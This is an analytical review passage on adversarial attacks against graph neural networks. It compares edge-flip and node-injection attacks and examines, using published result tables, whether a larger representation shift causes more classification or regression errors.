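If the nodes or graphs have labels, the two model runs used to measure the representation shift can also be used to count new errors. An experiment can therefore test whether the flips that shift the representation most also cause the most new errors. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* tests this on nine combinations of model and dataset. It compares Prob-PGD, which maximises the mean shift for the given features, with Wst-PGD, which maximises the worst-case shift over all features, and with random flips.

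### Shifts in filters and untrained networks

The first experiments measure only the shift. They use the filters $A$ and $D - A$ on six graphs of 34 to 50 nodes: four from random-graph models, the social network of a karate club, and one protein from the ENZYMES dataset. The protein has 18 measured features, and the researchers generated 100 random features for each of the other graphs. Every attack made 20 edge flips. The paper describes this as less than 2% of the possible edges in most of the graphs, which is true of the three with 50 nodes. But 20 flips is large relative to the number of existing edges, since the karate club graph has only 78.

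Prob-PGD caused the largest overall shift on every graph with both filters. This result tests the search more than the theory, because the researchers computed the matrix $K$ from the same features they used to measure the shift. Measuring the shift on fresh features would have been a harder test.

The next experiments use five-layer GCNs on random graphs of 100 nodes in two communities, again with 20 flips. The researchers drew the weights at random 200 times instead of training them. Prob-PGD again caused the largest shift at every layer, but its lead shrank in the later layers. *On the Stability* suggests that this happens because the theoretical bound gets looser with depth and because repeated averaging makes the representations of all nodes more alike. The networks were untrained, so these runs give no information about errors.

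### Trained models on molecules, proteins and Cora

The main experiment attacks three kinds of trained two-layer models with fixed weights: a GCN, the simplified GIN, and SGC (simplified graph convolution), which is a GCN without $\sigma$ between its layers. MUTAG contains 188 molecules in two classes, and ENZYMES contains 600 proteins in six. The researchers trained ten models of each kind on 80% of the graphs in one of these datasets, or on the usual 140 labelled documents in Cora.

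The budgets are much larger than usual. On Cora, each attack made 1,000 flips, equal to 18% of the number of edges. For molecules and proteins, the appendix defines the budget as 5% of $n^2$ for a graph with $n$ nodes. A MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms and about 20 bonds on average, so the attacker may make up to 16 flips. A budget of 5% of the existing edges would allow one.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Random flips | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
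|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 70.0 ± 2.7 | 73.2 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 2.4 | 42.9 ± 4.9 |
| MUTAG, GIN | 82.9 ± 4.6 | 70.5 ± 4.8 | 76.3 ± 8.2 | 76.6 ± 8.0 |
| MUTAG, SGC | 69.0 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.2 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 41.6 ± 3.9 |
| ENZYMES, GCN | 56.3 ± 3.1 | 49.6 ± 3.9 | 52.6 ± 3.6 | 44.3 ± 2.1 |
| ENZYMES, GIN | 56.8 ± 3.0 | 45.8 ± 2.6 | 39.8 ± 3.3 | 36.8 ± 4.6 |
| ENZYMES, SGC | 54.8 ± 3.5 | 45.5 ± 2.9 | 48.8 ± 4.3 | 40.8 ± 3.8 |
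| Cora, GCN | 80.1 ± 0.5 | 78.3 ± 0.8 | 78.5 ± 0.4 | 77.9 ± 0.3 |
| Cora, GIN | 74.9 ± 1.9 | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 73.8 ± 2.1 | 56.7 ± 4.6 |
| Cora, SGC | 80.3 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 0.3 |

| Representation shift | Random flips | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 2.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 ± 0.13 | 3.09 ± 0.16 |
| MUTAG, GIN | 28.6 ± 2.3 | 37.5 ± 9.5 | 96.3 ± 11.4 |
| MUTAG, SGC | 3.57 ± 0.17 | 3.11 ± 0.16 | 5.21 ± 0.25 |
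| ENZYMES, GCN | 15.3 ± 0.7 | 11.5 ± 0.5 | 17.9 ± 0.9 |
| ENZYMES, GIN | 81.3 ± 11.3 | 264.9 ± 34.7 | 297.9 ± 57.1 |
| ENZYMES, SGC | 36.4 ± 1.2 | 27.2 ± 0.9 | 43.6 ± 1.6 |
| Cora, GCN | 93 ± 4 | 97 ± 7 | 106 ± 5 |
| Cora, GIN | 974 ± 496 | 16,901 ± 12,495 | 43,565 ± 33,035 |
| Cora, SGC | 136 ± 4 | 151 ± 5 | 160 ± 6 |

Prob-PGD caused the largest shift in all nine cases and the lowest accuracy in eight. The effect is clearest on MUTAG, where the GCN and SGC each lost 27 points of accuracy. An accuracy of 42.9% is worse than always choosing the more common of the two classes, which is right at least half the time. The flips may have pushed most molecules towards the rarer class. On Cora, the GCN and SGC were only 0.4 and 0.6 points less accurate under Prob-PGD than under random flips, a difference of four to six documents in a test set of 1,000.

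The exception is the GIN on MUTAG, where the order is exactly reversed. Random flips caused the smallest shift and the lowest accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself, because the test set has only 38 molecules and six points amount to two or three of them. A GIN with three layers of weights in each step gave nearly the same result, with 70.5% under random flips and 77.1% under Prob-PGD. (The appendix also lists a version with two such layers, but its MUTAG figures match the simplified model's to the last digit, so they are probably a copying error.)

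Shift and accuracy loss agree much less often when random flips are compared with Wst-PGD. In six of the nine cases, the attack with the larger shift reduced accuracy less. Some of these differences are tiny, but on Cora, Wst-PGD moved the GIN's representation 17 times as far as random flips did and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 3.2 for random flips. For the two GINs with more layers of weights, Wst-PGD's shift was 15 and 7 times as large, and it reduced accuracy less than half as much. ENZYMES was the only dataset where the three attacks had the same order by shift and by accuracy loss for every model.

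### Why a large shift may cause few errors

The Wst-PGD result is probably due to the flips being concentrated on a few nodes. The worst-case objective rewards clustered flips, and 1,000 new edges fit among 46 nodes, less than 2% of Cora. A GIN sums over neighbours, so the values in such a cluster can grow about 45-fold per layer, and a few nodes account for nearly all of the shift. Misclassifying all of them would hardly affect the accuracy on 1,000 test documents. By contrast, 1,000 random flips change the links of about half of all nodes.

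For a single node, the effect depends on where its representation lies and which way it moves. Suppose a linear classifier gives class $c$ the score $z_c = v_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ is the node's representation and $c^*$ its true class. A correctly classified node stays correct if, for every other class $c$,

$$\|h' - h\| < \frac{z_{c^*} - z_c}{\|v_{c^*} - v_c\|}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from $h$ to the boundary between the two classes. An error therefore requires a shift of at least this distance, but a shift that large doesn't always cause one. The following example has two classes, and the margin is the first coordinate of the representation.

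| Old and new representation | Shift | Margin before | Margin after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) to (3, 11) | 10 | 3 | 3 | None |
| (3, 1) to (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 | Still correct |
| (0.2, 1) to (−0.1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | New error |
| (−0.5, 1) to (2.5, 1) | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | Corrects an error |

The largest shift has no effect because it is in a direction that doesn't change the scores. If the representation has 64 dimensions and there are seven classes, the differences between scores depend on at most six dimensions, after a suitable rotation. A shift in a random direction has, on average, at most about 9% of its squared length in those six dimensions.

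The scale of the representation also differs between models, even those of the same kind. Across the trained GINs on Cora, the spread of Prob-PGD's shift is three-quarters of its mean, while the spread in accuracy is only a quarter of the mean drop in accuracy. Dividing Prob-PGD's shift by the shift from random flips gives 1.1 for the GCN and 45 for the GIN. This ratio correctly identifies the GIN as more vulnerable, since it lost 18.3 points of accuracy and the GCN lost 2.2. But the ratio isn't proportional to the damage, since the GIN lost only about six times as much accuracy under Prob-PGD as under random flips. The value of 45 is also uncertain because the shift varies so much between trained GINs. Computing the ratio for each trained model and reporting the median would be more informative than dividing the two averages.

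### How much damage an attack without labels misses

In the 2019 experiments on edge attacks, PGD with cross-entropy lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 9.8 percentage points with about 271 flips. Prob-PGD made almost four times as many flips but lowered accuracy by less than a quarter as much. The set-ups differ, because the 2019 attack used the model's weights and predicted labels, Prob-PGD uses neither, and the two groups trained their own GCNs. *On the Stability* excludes label-based attacks from its comparison because they depend on a particular loss, so it does not report results for both kinds of attack on the same model.

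Even so, a gap this large suggests that Prob-PGD is a poor way to find the most errors a GCN can make on Cora. Its objective does not favour nodes near the decision boundary, which take the fewest flips to misclassify. A tester who has labels should therefore not conclude from a small loss under Prob-PGD that the model is robust.

### Maximising the shift with new nodes

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) maximises the shift without using gradients. Its attack, PEA (perturbation by eigenvector alignment), adds new nodes to a trained model's input graph without changing the existing links. The attacker runs the model once and computes the weights of the new links from the resulting node representations. For a node classifier, these representations are the class scores.

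The derivation uses a two-layer SGC without self-links. Let $B$ hold the weights of the links between existing and new nodes, and let $Y = XW$ be the features after multiplication by the trained weights. If the new nodes have only zeros as features, they can only pass on what they receive. The extra information travels from an existing node to a new one and back, which changes the output by $BB^\top Y$. With a limit $\Delta$ on the length of $B$, the solution is

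$$\max_{\|B\|_F \le \Delta} \|BB^\top Y\|_F^2 = \Delta^4 \lambda_1, \qquad B = \Delta\, u w^\top$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $YY^\top$, $u$ the corresponding eigenvector of length 1, and $w$ any vector of length 1. The output of node $i$ then moves by $\Delta^2 u_i\, u^\top Y$, so all nodes move along the same line and only the distance varies. An attacker who doesn't know $Y$ uses the model's output instead. PEA also sets negative link weights to zero, since a simple check on the input would remove them.

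Kohli and Sikdar set the number of new nodes to a fraction of the number of existing nodes. The table shows how many points of accuracy SGC lost when the new links had random weights and when PEA chose the weights.

| New nodes | Cora, random | Cora, PEA | Citeseer, random | Citeseer, PEA | Pubmed, random | Pubmed, PEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 33.3 | 41.6 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
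| 10% | 56.4 | 58.7 | 23.9 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 42.1 |

PEA did more damage than random weights at 5% and 10%, but not at 1%, even though Kohli and Sikdar report that its shift was consistently larger. Random weights were also very effective. At 5% on Cora, they did more damage than the best of four earlier node-adding attacks, which lowered SGC's accuracy by 28.3 points.

The likely reason is that the budget limits the sum of the squared link weights. With 135 new nodes on Cora, it allows at most 625 whole links. If the budget is spread evenly over all possible new links, each gets a weight of about 0.04, and the weights add up to about 15,000, nearly three times the number of links in the original graph. The attack therefore depends heavily on the model accepting fractional links.

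Kohli and Sikdar also let the attacker write directly into the normalised matrix, the case that the derivation covers. With only two new nodes, SGC's accuracy on Cora fell from 86.9% to 27.7%. The macro F1 score, which averages a measure of precision and recall over the classes, fell to 6.2%. A model that assigns every node to a class containing 27.7% of them has a macro F1 of 6.2% over seven classes. The attack therefore seems to have pushed all nodes into one class, which fits the finding that they all move along the same line. The Pubmed figures, 39.8% accuracy and 19.0% macro F1, match in the same way. Raising the budget a hundredfold should make the shift at least a hundred times larger, but it caused no further errors, as expected if all nodes already had the same predicted class and were only pushed further in the same direction.

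How a model combined information from neighbouring nodes mattered more than which model it was. With 5% new nodes on Cora, GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours, lost 3.1 points, while a GIN lost about 50. Switching the GIN to averaging reduced its loss to 4.7 points, and switching GraphSAGE to summing raised its loss to 49.3. Averaging divides by the total link weight, which dilutes many weak links. But GraphSAGE lost 54.5 points when the new nodes had random features instead of zeros, so its small loss under the basic attack does not show that it is robust in general.

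### Regression has no margin

A regression model predicts a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. If it computes this number as a weighted sum of the representation's entries, any shift that changes the sum, however slightly, changes the prediction, although the new prediction may be closer to the truth. Consistent with this, Kohli and Sikdar find that graph regression is much more sensitive to the shift than classification. The table gives a GIN's prediction error on five molecular datasets after the attacker added five nodes. In the degree column, the link weights depend on how many links each existing node has.

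| Dataset | No attack | Random weights | Degree | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv | 1.11 | 2.28 | 2.35 | 2.15 |
| ESOL | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| ZINC | 0.73 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
| AQSOL | 1.55 | 9.68 | 11.51 | 8.24 |

PEA increased prediction error by 37% to 430%. In graph classification, accuracy usually fell as the attacker added nodes, but a larger budget didn't always lower it further, notably on MUTAG and on IMDB-BINARY, a set of small networks of film actors. Kohli and Sikdar explain that a shift can also raise the score of the correct class. The contrast between the two sets of results supports their claim only roughly, because prediction error and accuracy have different units. Counting the predictions that miss by more than a fixed tolerance would allow a closer comparison.

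In regression, too, the attack designed to cause the largest shift is not always the most damaging. Random weights increased the error more than PEA did on FreeSolv, on AQSOL, and on the largest of three road networks in a traffic-forecasting test, where weighted links are a normal part of the input. On that network, at the highest budget, PEA raised the mean absolute error from 3.5 to 5.8, random weights raised it to 8.7, and degree-based weights raised it to 9.7. Either the formula for a linear model no longer gives the largest shift in a complex forecasting model, or much of the shift doesn't affect the forecast.

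### Other evidence on shift and error

Some studies find that representations and accuracy change together as a graph changes more. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) trained a GNN, fixed its weights, and then added random edges while deleting the same number of others. As the share of changed edges grew, the length of the representation and the accuracy both fell. The representation must have shifted by at least the change in its length. *Tree Mover's Distance* (2022) had found a similar link between a GNN's performance and a distance between input graphs, which compares their neighbourhoods. But more changes to a graph tend to increase both the shift and the errors. A correlation across budgets therefore doesn't show that, of two attacks with the same budget, the one with the larger shift causes more errors.

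Differences in representation scale don't always distort a comparison between models. *AdvSynGNN* (2026) reports the shift on a protein network both as a total and relative to the length of each node's representation. By both measures, a GCN's representations shifted about three times as far as those of the paper's own hardened model. The totals were 27.3 and 8.9, and the relative shifts were 0.38 and 0.13.

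*SAGMAN* (2024) gives each node an instability score, which is high if the model places the node far from others that were close to it in the input. Under the weakest of three Nettack settings on Cora, the cosine similarity between representations before and after the attack was 0.99 for stable nodes and 0.90 for unstable ones. Under the strongest setting, it was 0.97 for stable nodes and 0.81 for unstable ones.

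In a separate test, the researchers attacked 40 nodes that the GCN had classified correctly. Nettack fooled the GCN on 39 of the 40 when they chose nodes by instability score, 37 when they chose by the model's confidence, and 29 when they used Nettack's own selection. With FGA, another gradient-based attack, the numbers were 39, 31 and 34. Nodes whose representations move easily therefore seem easier to misclassify, but confidence, which reflects the margin, was almost as good a guide under Nettack. A more direct test would keep the budget fixed, divide each node's shift by its distance to the decision boundary, and check how well this ratio predicts misclassification.
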